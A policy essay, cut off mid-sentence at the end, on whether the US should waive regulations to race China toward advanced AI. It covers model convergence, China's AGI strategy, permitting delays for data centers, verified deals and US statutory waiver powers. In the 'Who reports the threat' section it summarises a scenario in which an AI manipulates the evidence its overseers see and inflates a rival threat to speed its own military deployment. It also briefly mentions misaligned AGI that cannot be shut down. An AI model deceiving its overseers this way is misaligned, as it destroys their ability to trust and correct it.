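Some of these figures make the convergence look greater than it is. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but a gap has to shrink when both models approach full marks. Abiri also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly spent $6 million training a model comparable to one that cost about $100 million in the US. He acknowledges that DeepSeek's overall development costs were probably much higher.

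His evidence on how much regulation slows AI companies is mixed. He points out that China regulates AI too. Baidu, for example, had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators assessed its security. This is a good answer to the claim that rules slow only America. However, six months is nearly as long as the average American lead over China, so a slow approval can set a company back a long way in a race.

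Abiri also describes regulation that saved time. IBM reported that common standards on the origin of data cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58%. Britain's financial regulator cut authorization times by 40% with a "sandbox" where firms test products under supervision. Firms that completed the tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, although they may well have been stronger to begin with.

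The FDA provides a better example. After Congress introduced fees and deadlines in a 1992 law, the agency's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. Companies still needed approval, so this is evidence for speeding up reviews rather than waiving them. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

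In assessing the net security benefit, Abiri expects fake content and cyberattacks to be the main danger in the near term. Governments could respond by requiring labels that record where an image came from, making platforms disclose how they promote content, and holding companies liable for harm, all of which require regulation. He fears that within a few years AI could help many more people make biological weapons, and that nobody could recall a dangerous model once its developer had released it openly. Later still, a misaligned AGI might be impossible to repair or shut down. In each case deregulation would remove the tools for dealing with the danger, while rivals would soon have the same AI.

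Abiri relies partly on *AI 2027* for the long-term danger. The scenario illustrates how a race could erode safety, but it can't be evidence that one would. His article also concerns rules for AI itself, such as safety tests and disclosure, rather than zoning or air permits. His point about short-lived leads still applies to a factory permit, since speed is worth less if its benefits fade. His point about losing control applies to an economic zone mainly because an AI runs it.

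### Why a lead might still matter

One of the three arguments for racing to AGI that Abiri considers is that democracies should get there first, so that authoritarian governments can't impose their values. He replies that authoritarian governments could steal or copy the result, and notes that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model (the numbers that encode what it has learned) leaked online in 2023. Another argument is that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study. He answers that researchers already have full access to current models and still struggle to fix the models' failures, and that careful rules can leave room for research. For example, biologists continued to work on recombinant DNA under strict guidelines after the 1975 Asilomar conference.

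The best argument for seeking a lead is that capabilities compound, while discoveries about safety spread to everyone. Abiri replies that treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention restrained offensive programs without preventing defensive research. But chemical weapons can't help develop their successors, as AI might. American and Chinese models converged in 2024, when people still did most of the research, and the leader could pull away once AI does it. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

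A lead can also give a country time to be careful. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front, but a country that is two months ahead cannot. The AI Futures Project lists the pressure to cut corners on safety among the main lessons of its scenario. This is a good reason to want a larger lead, but it supports waiving rules that delay construction, if they really do, much better than it supports waiving rules that keep the AI under control.

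### What China is racing toward

China may not be racing toward superintelligence, though American leaders often assume it is. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's warning of an "AI arms race" and points out that this narrative depends on China racing toward AGI too.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2025, President Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". In August 2025, the national government issued its AI+ plan for using AI throughout the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has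 said that AGI is a certainty and that artificial superintelligence is the ultimate goal. Johnson thinks advanced research and widespread use support each other in this strategy, so evidence that China is pursuing one isn't evidence that it is neglecting the other.

Johnson's evidence is strongest for cities and companies, which name AGI as a goal. He has to infer more about the national leadership's goals. He acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech on AI didn't use the term, and interprets the AI+ plan's references to AI agents and large models as a commitment to "applied AGI".

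Lu Chuanying of Tongji University reaches a different conclusion in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Lu writes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. They treat general AI as infrastructure that should spread through the economy, whereas American policy concentrates resources on a few companies' most advanced models. Lu considers neither approach superior. China's carries less risk of relying on a single technology, but coordination is costly and breakthroughs are hard to predict.

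In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026), Kyle Chan similarly argues that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots. He names Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions who talk about AGI. Chan attributes the approach partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of advanced chips and money. If he is right about the shortage, obtaining more chips could change China's priorities.

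Many American analysts share Chan's view. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* mentions several, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who thinks AGI distracts American firms while China puts near-term applications first. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and says American companies use it to argue for new energy infrastructure and for scrapping state regulation. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) concludes that the two countries are "running very different races", which makes it hard to judge whose strategy is better.

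Chinese leaders have also begun to talk about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, in which he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang described reckless competition between countries as a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are a one-sided selection.

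Xi's meaning is also uncertain. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she thinks he may not mean AI with goals of its own, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing has become more interested in safety because Chinese models are now approaching the frontier.

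On balance, the evidence suggests that some Chinese companies and local governments are pursuing AGI, while national policy gives at least as much weight to applications. That weakens the idea of a sprint toward superintelligence, but not the concern about industrial competition, because a country that puts AI into its factories is a more direct rival in an industrial buildup than one that only trains larger models. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

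The two countries are competing in military AI. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that each regards the other as its principal competitor and that neither is likely to make concessions. Each side's new weapons put pressure on the other to match them, so both could "win the race but lose security". This resembles the outcome in the table where both states waive and each gets 2. But a competition to equip armies and factories lasts for decades and has no endpoint, so a few months' delay for a permit matters less than it would if the first country to reach superintelligence won everything.

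### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models.

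Developers and evaluators can disagree about the same model. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whereas CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5 and concluded that the gap was widening. Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, as scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

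The Next Web reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, although American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. This is consistent with a gap of seven or eight months, because two models can be months apart in development and still get similar scores, especially on tests that are easy for both.

The gap is small enough that a one-year American delay could put China ahead. But it has also lasted three years while the US kept its permits and zoning rules, which suggests that those rules haven't yet erased its lead. Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American models. Chan reports that Anthropic has accused three of them of "distillation", or training their own models on another model's answers, though he thinks this explains only part of their success. To the extent that distillation works, faster American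 progress also speeds up China's.

All these comparisons use released models. If American companies keep much stronger models for internal use, the real gap is larger than the public figures show. If AI starts to automate research, the lead in internal models would matter most.

### Who reports the threat

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AIs that gain from being believed warn about enemy weapons after China has offered to pause. After Agent-5 gives its warning, American commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and deploy Agent-5 faster throughout the military and the arms industry. The AI Futures Project also writes that Agent-5 knows what evidence would make its overseers trust it and arranges for that evidence to appear.

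People have exaggerated a rival's weapons without AI. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap". In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force, whose missile program depended on the threat, dissented and estimated about 50. Historians now usually give the true figure as four. The US had dozens by then, so it was ahead.

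The buildup continued after the correction. The US deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the US. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet buildup was a response to the American one, but the sequence resembles the one in *AI 2027*, where a doubtful warning comes before a real arms race.

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. So the missile gap doesn't show that warnings about China are false, but it does show the value of evidence from sources that don't gain by the warning. Satellites provided such evidence in 1961, and CAISI and Epoch AI provide some for AI models today, though they can't see a secret military project.

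### A verified deal

The main alternative to racing is an agreement that each country can check. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how the agreement in *AI 2040* would work. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the US and China could order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and both could send inspectors. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power consumption of data centers. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to data centers where each country could monitor what the other was training. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

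Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares some American fears about AI and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The two governments have at least started to talk. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xiao and colleagues.

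The payoffs in the table give a rough idea of how good the monitoring would have to be. Suppose c is zero, a state caught waiving rules gets 2 because its rival immediately does the same, and an undetected cheat gets 4. If the chance of detection is q, a cheat can expect 4 − 2q. Complying gives 3, so cheating is worse once q exceeds one half. A more decisive lead makes a deal more necessary but also harder to make safe. If an undetected cheat gained a decisive advantage worth 10, the expected payoff from cheating would be 10 − 8q, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 87.5%.

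The 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss are a serious objection to a deal. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with that little computing power, but a deal might not last that long. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Training also gets cheaper every year, and once a small, easily hidden cluster of computers can train a dangerous AI, inspecting large data centers won't be enough.

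Sun Chenghao, a co-author of the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks openness is unlikely soon because the US and China keep their nuclear forces and other strategic weapons so secret and have little trust in each other. He would start with less sensitive subjects, such as assessing the risks of AI. Abiri adds that both governments resist binding limits, the US because it argues that authoritarian rivals would ignore them, and China because it objects to any framework that might contain its progress. China has called for global governance, but that is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into its data centers.

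A deal that enforces a tie is attractive to China but not to the US, which would give up its lead. How much the US would lose depends on whether that lead could become decisive. A seven-month lead that China keeps nearly closing is worth less than one that automated research will soon multiply. But a lead large enough to make a tie unattractive to the US would also give it more time to follow its own rules.

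## Are rules what slows building?

Even if the United States is in a race it must win, waiving rules helps only if rules are what slows building. *AI 2027* never argues for this bottleneck premise, but its co-author Scott Alexander does so briefly, speaking only for himself, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Alexander gives factory build times and regulations as examples of what could stop AI from changing the economy quickly. He imagines the first superintelligent AIs sitting in data centers while the rest of the world is unchanged. Special economic zones look to him like "a natural solution" in which the AIs get some land, even a random desert, and are allowed to cover it with factories. He thinks the AIs would probably start in existing car factories and need the zones at the next stage.

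Alexander expects governments to agree because of China. If full automation made an economy grow by 50% a year and half-hearted automation by 25%, he thinks a long delay would be "slow-motion national suicide". At those rates, the faster of two economies that started equal would be 1.7 times as large as the other after three years. But rules are only one of many possible reasons for half-hearted automation.

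The premise that rules are what slows building is more plausible for a future with superintelligence than for today. A new factory needs designs, managers, physical work and approvals. AI could supply the designs and management almost immediately, leaving the physical work and the approvals. If AI then sped up the physical work too, approvals would take a growing share of the total time. AI could also write and review the applications, but it couldn't shorten fixed waiting periods, such as a 30-day comment period.

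### How a fixed delay affects growth

Suppose a country's industry can double every 12 months. In three years it doubles three times and grows 8-fold. If every round of new factories must first wait six months for approval, each doubling takes 18 months. Industry then doubles only twice in three years and grows 4-fold, so the wait halves final output.

The same wait reduces growth far more when building is faster. With a three-month doubling time, industry doubles 12 times in three years and grows 4,096-fold. If a six-month wait is added to each doubling, industry doubles only four times and grows 16-fold, so final output is more than 99% lower.

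Both calculations assume that building starts only after approval. If the two happen at the same time, the slower one determines the total time. A six-month approval adds no delay if the factory takes 12 months to build. If the factory takes three months, approval is the slower step, and industry doubles every six months. A government could also review a whole site once, at the start, and let every later factory rely on that review.

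| Approvals | Three-year growth, 12-month doubling | Three-year growth, 3-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Six months before each doubling | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Six months alongside each doubling | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Six months once, at the start | 5.7-fold | 1,024-fold |

So when building is slow, rescheduling approvals can work as well as waiving them. When building is very fast, a single early review preserves much more growth than repeated reviews. But it would require officials to approve factories nobody had designed yet, and an AI that kept inventing new processes could soon make their review irrelevant.

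### How fast AI could build

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how quickly physical industry could grow once AI can do all cognitive work. In the first stage, when AI directs human labor, they expect workers to become about twice as productive, better-run organizations to triple output, and people leaving desk jobs to double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round down to about 10.

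Regulation could slow this stage, but much of the tenfold gain would come from existing factories. Like the converted car plants in *AI 2027*, these factories already have most of their permits.

Robots come next. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots able to build more robots could at first double in about a year. They reach this figure in two ways:

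- US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, so factories that only made more factories would take about two years to double. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But doubling that fast would mean putting up new factories in weeks, when they now take one to two years. Allowing for this, and for cheaper AI labor, gives about a year or less.

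Neither estimate includes time for permits. A one-year doubling time is close to the slower case in the table, where a six-month approval adds no delay if it runs alongside construction.

Growth should then accelerate as robots get cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, industry would double every 12 months for three years, then every six months for another 18 months, and then every three months. By the time it reached that last rate, it would be 64 times its original size. Approvals would therefore start to do the most damage about four and a half years in, which gives a government some time to redesign its procedures.

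Alexander cites Willow Run, the bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build during the Second World War, as an example of very fast building. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. He attributes the speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories. NEPA and the Clean Air Act didn't exist yet, so physical work probably accounts for most of the three years. Alexander admits he is skeptical that superintelligence could do the same in one year.

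### What delays a data center today

Data centers are the best current test of the premise that rules are the bottleneck, because companies are building many of them and urgently want to finish. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. They estimate that a one-year delay would cost a data center in the United States about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it less, $441 million.

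They estimate that a typical US project takes 24 months from announcement to first operation, or about 18 months with its own power supply and 30 months if it waits for the grid. The projects they examined averaged 13 and 25 months, respectively, but they raised their estimates because waits for the grid are getting longer and their data may overrepresent unusually fast projects.

These figures leave out most of the time developers spend getting land-use permits, since companies usually announce a data center only after they have one. They also leave out projects that never get that far. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* reports that New York imposed a one-year moratorium on very large data centers in July 2026. A project stopped by the moratorium wouldn't be recorded as having a long construction time.

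Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) covers the earlier approvals. Anthropic needs data centers for its own models, so it has an interest in faster permits. The report describes state and local zoning, which can take several years, as "especially onerous" and one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. Federal environmental reviews under NEPA can also take years, though many data centers on private land don't need them.

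The table gives the main waits. Many of them overlap, so they can't simply be added up.

| Step | US time | Main cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review, where it applies | Can take years | Rules | Anthropic |
| State and local zoning | Can take several years | Rules | Anthropic |
| Building a very large data center | 18–24 months | Physical work | Anthropic |
| Obtaining on-site power | 1–2 years | Equipment | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
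| Delivery of a large gas turbine | 2–3 years or more | Equipment | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Delivery of a large transformer | Over 2 years on average, up to 5 | Equipment | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | About 5 years | Rules and equipment | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| New transmission line | Over 10 years on average | Largely rules | Anthropic |

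New transmission lines take the longest, but not every site needs them. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the biggest problem for most data centers is the grid connection. A data center can connect faster than a new power plant if the grid has spare capacity, but many grids don't, so data centers there have to wait for new plants too.

Rules account for only part of this wait. In 2024, new power projects above 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, then took another 35 to start commercial operation. Instant approval would have removed less than half of the total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues blame both slow regulators and equipment shortages. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028. Waiving every permit tomorrow would add developers to the line for turbines without increasing the number that factories make.

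The two sources disagree about how far approvals and construction can overlap. Anthropic says developers must generally get every approval except the grid connection before construction starts, so it calculated in July 2025 that a gigawatt-scale data center meant to open in 2028 had to have its permits by 2026. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe an Indiana data center, built by Amazon for Anthropic, where construction and air permitting overlapped and nearly 500 megawatts were running within 18 months.

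OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gives an idea of how much time a waiver could save. The project received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, but the first phase still took 13 to 16 months, depending on the measure. That is 8 to 11 months less than the average of 24, and some of the difference probably came from better access to power and equipment. A waiver could save much more where a zoning dispute would otherwise last for years.

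Changing a rule can also work better than removing it. Most American grid operators make a new power plant wait until they have upgraded the lines for peak demand. Texas lets plants connect first and limits their output when the lines are full. It connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere. Even adding a rule, such as a payment requirement, can save time, because developers often clog the queue with speculative requests for grid connections. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-center requests "vanish" when developers have to pay.

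### Would an authoritarian state build faster?

China added more than 400 gigawatts of power generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, according to Anthropic. Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months. Laxer standards are part of the reason, but Anthropic thinks politics matters more. The national government limits how long cities may take to decide on a permit, and local governments rely on income from land leases and infrastructure. Many officials also skirt environmental reviews. Anthropic says the US should not copy this system.

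Rules don't explain the whole tenfold gap. American electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades, so utilities had little reason to build. China's abundant electricity also hasn't put it ahead in AI computing. In 2025 it had 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, while the US had about three-quarters. China's bottleneck is the supply of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it has more than enough land and power for every AI chip it can plausibly make, so faster permits would do little for its data centers.

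Factories could be different. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 Forethought podcast episode, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. A country could become the dominant industrial power even if it lost the race to AGI. They also discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology. In recent history, countries have taken roughly 30 years to double their output.

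Central control may give China an advantage in building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that China can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital to the projects it favors. China may also have an advantage in controlling what its companies sell abroad. Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025) that a leading country could pull away from all others only if it stopped them from copying its technology. American companies would compete to sell that technology, and he doubts that the US is coordinated enough to stop them.

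China also has an advantage in manufacturing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) argues that innovation follows manufacturing, so China's dominance in components gives it a head start on later technologies. Davidson expects most manufacturing to happen outside the US even if the US leads in AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. American AIs might, for example, direct German workers in German factories to build robots. Deregulated zones in America wouldn't quickly change where most manufacturing happens.

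There are several reasons to doubt the authoritarian advantage:

- Trade: Davidson notes that no country can make everything it needs, and that making advanced chips takes essential steps in many countries. The US and its allies together produce more than half of world output, so they could outgrow China as a bloc.
- Copying: sealing off an economy from spies, hackers and people who take exported products apart would be very hard even for a well-coordinated state.
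- Demand: the economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu, in Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism. They think one needs strong demand, which China lacks.
- Hidden failures: Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite the Chernobyl disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea as results of systems in which people were reluctant to report bad news.

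The historical argument is weaker than it sounds, because there have been few industrial revolutions and China could adopt one that began elsewhere. The risk of hidden failures seems more important, because a zone run by a possibly misaligned AI depends on people reporting problems early.

The data-center timelines don't show much of an authoritarian advantage either. In the United Arab Emirates, where officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, a project takes about 22 months, only two months less than in the US. The same project takes 42 months in Germany and 40 in South Korea, so the US and Germany, both democracies, differ by about 18 months. However, the model's ten countries don't include China, and a data center is much simpler to build than an entire industrial economy.

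### Demand, materials and money

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. If demand, materials or finance would limit growth anyway, waiving rules would achieve little. James Pethokoukis, who writes Faster, Please!, makes a similar objection to *AI 2040*, in which the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037. He takes superintelligence seriously but thinks economics and public backlash make such growth impossible. The author Sebastian Mallaby told Pethokoukis in an interview that AI is advancing extremely fast but companies will take a long time to reorganize around it.

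Demand already matters more than speed for data centers. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 5% more revenue raises a data center's lifetime value by 8.5%, while avoiding a year's delay raises it by 5.5%. Taxpayers or lenders still have to pay for an arms race, which is usually said to create its own demand because a government will buy weapons and the factories to make them even if consumers don't want more goods.

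Forethought replies that material shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have used scarce resources more efficiently, replaced them with others or found better ways to mine them. This is good evidence about the next tenfold increase in output but weaker evidence about the next thousandfold one. It is also little evidence of how quickly shortages end, which matters because a shortage that eventually ends can still determine who wins a three-year race. Buyers waited about a year for a large transformer before the pandemic and now wait more than two, despite years of high demand.

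Finance could soon limit building. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US GDP. If that doubled every year, it would reach 32% of today's GDP after four years, which is more than the country's total investment now. Alexander expects investors to pay anyway, since few would turn down a stake in a superintelligence. A robot that paid for itself in a year would return about 100% annually, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of capital for big technology companies at around 6%. Returns that high would soon attract enough money, provided that somebody wanted to buy what the robots made.

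## US laws that allow rules to be waived for national security

A president can't suspend a rule just because it slows building while the country is in a race. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because no act of Congress had given him that power. A president who wanted the zones in *AI 2027* would likewise need a statute that allowed him to waive each rule.

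Many statutes let an official waive a rule for national security or in an emergency. They differ a lot in who decides, what the official must find first, how long the waiver lasts and what a court can do about it.

### Border barriers

The broadest waiver power in US law is for building walls and roads at the border. Section 102(c) of the 1996 immigration act originally allowed waivers of only the National Environmental Policy Act and the Endangered Species Act. Since Congress rewrote it in 2005, it has let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" that the secretary considers an obstacle to building quickly. In a notice for part of the California border, the secretary described making this decision "in my sole discretion" (Federal Register, 2025).

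The secretary doesn't have to hold a hearing or prove that a particular law is causing delay. A waiver takes effect when the department publishes it, and it has no expiry date. Opponents have 60 days to sue, and they can argue only that the waiver violates the Constitution. If they lose in the district court, their only appeal is to the Supreme Court, which can refuse to hear it. Several groups have argued that Congress gave too much lawmaking power to one official. District judges rejected the argument, and the Supreme Court declined to take the cases.

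Secretaries from both parties have used the power. The Biden administration waived 26 federal laws in Starr County, Texas, in 2023. On 2 July 2026 the department added laws to a waiver it had issued in February for the Big Bend area of Texas, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Determination of Waiver for Construction of Border Wall* (2026). The waivers typically cover federal, state and local laws on the environment, public land and historic sites. In 2020 the department also waived rules on government contracts.

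This waiver power is the closest equivalent in US law to what *AI 2027* describes as "red tape is waived", and it shows that Congress can create such a power in a single sentence. But it covers only barriers and roads near the border, so it does not authorize a secretary to waive rules for a drone factory.

### Hazardous air pollution

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a factory or power plant from limits on hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury and benzene. The president must determine that the technology to meet the limit is not available and that the exemption is in the country's national security interests. An exemption lasts up to two years and can be renewed.

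No president used this power before 2025. By December of that year, President Trump had used it seven times for more than 180 facilities, including nearly a third of the country's coal-fired power plants, according to a complaint from the environmental law group Earthjustice (2025). The complaint is about coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking, and Earthjustice argues that neither condition was met. The environmental group NRDC argues in *A Free Pass to Polluters* that none of the seven proclamations gives a meaningful technological or security reason.

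The White House has defended the exemptions for plants that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer. A spokesperson quoted in Truthout's *New Lawsuit Challenges Trump’s Exemptions for Polluters* said that the stricter rule would have undermined national security by forcing plants to close and disrupting the supply of medical equipment. If the courts accept this reasoning, "national security" could justify exemptions for makers of almost any product the country relies on.

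The statute doesn't say whether a court can review the president's two determinations. The law normally used to challenge federal agencies' decisions doesn't apply to the president, so opponents have to show he went beyond what Congress allowed, which is harder than showing he decided badly.

The exemption would help a new factory less than an old one. Limits for new plants are based on what the cleanest similar plant already achieves, so it is difficult to argue that the technology to meet them doesn't exist. The exemption also covers only pollutants on the hazardous list. Gas turbines at a data center emit some formaldehyde, which is on the list, but their construction permits mainly concern nitrogen oxides, which are not on it.

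### Endangered species

The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to approve or fund a project that would jeopardize the survival of a protected species. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, can grant exemptions. An exemption normally requires five votes and findings that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it is regionally or nationally important. The committee must also order steps to limit the harm.

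Under a separate clause, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for reasons of national security. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that the act doesn't define those reasons or specify what the finding should contain. The clause also sets no time limit.

The clause was first used in 2026. On 13 March, the defense secretary asked for an exemption for oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee, which had not met since 1992, granted it unanimously 18 days later. Most members thought the secretary's finding left them no choice.

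The fisheries agency had found that the oil companies' ships were likely to jeopardize the Rice's whale, but it had also proposed a technological way to avoid collisions, so drilling could continue. The secretary acknowledged this, but still used a military exemption to protect the industry from a lawsuit it might lose. He wanted to "eliminate the threat of vacatur", meaning the risk that a court would cancel the agency's opinion, according to *Endangered Species Act* by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

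Environmental groups sued over the exemption. They argue that the committee can act only after the wildlife agencies have found an unavoidable conflict, and that the secretary's finding was speculative. The government has argued that such challenges belong in a federal appeals court. The Congressional Research Service notes that there was no precedent on how the clause should work.

If the government's reading prevails, a defense secretary could exempt a zone's factories from this act by letter. But the clause covers only actions by federal agencies, so it wouldn't exempt a private factory that needs nothing from the federal government. The act would still bar that factory's owner from killing protected animals.

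### Federal sites and new chemicals

Several pollution laws let the president exempt a federal facility, usually for a year at a time, if he finds that doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the United States. The best-known case is the Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51. In 1995, after former workers sued over the burning of toxic waste there, President Clinton exempted the site from waste rules that would have required the government to disclose classified information. Later presidents kept renewing the exemption. The site is an example of a fenced area with its own rules for security reasons, but the government owns it, and the exemption is about secrecy and doesn't permit the Air Force to pollute.

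The Toxic Substances Control Act contains another exemption, which could matter more to AI-designed factories. The act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical, so the agency can review its risks. The agency must waive any part of the act if the president determines that national defense requires it. A company whose AI invented new materials every week would face this review constantly, and the president could have the review waived without asking Congress.

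### Emergency powers over energy

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run, or utilities to make temporary connections, during an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generating capacity. If an order conflicts with an environmental law, a company that obeys the order doesn't violate that law. Such an order must limit the plant to the hours needed and require it to follow the environmental law as far as practicable. It expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. Opponents can ask the department to reconsider an order and then go to a federal appeals court.

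The Trump administration has used these orders to keep old plants open. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the administration ordered it to keep running, and then renewed the order several times. Emergency orders don't always favor data centers. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government authorized a power distributor to move "large-load customers" onto their own back-up power if needed.

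President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The National Emergencies Act does not require a president to have any particular evidence for such a declaration. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In February 2025, the Senate voted down an attempt to end this emergency.

Christine Wallace writes in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025) that the declaration "didn't suspend laws". It gave agencies access to emergency powers that Congress had already written into other statutes. Wallace, an executive at Everstar who wants reactors built faster, lists emergency permits from the Army Corps of Engineers, emergency consultations about endangered species and shorter NEPA timelines. Nearly all of these measures speed up the approval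 process rather than waive its rules.

Wallace would go further and use section 202(c) to connect new reactors and large users of power to the grid without years of waiting. That would greatly stretch a power over temporary connections. By law, the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades, so Wallace may be right in practice that it has no natural time limit.

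### What the Defense Production Act can do

In *AI 2027* the president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to transfer rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The real act is narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three remaining parts:

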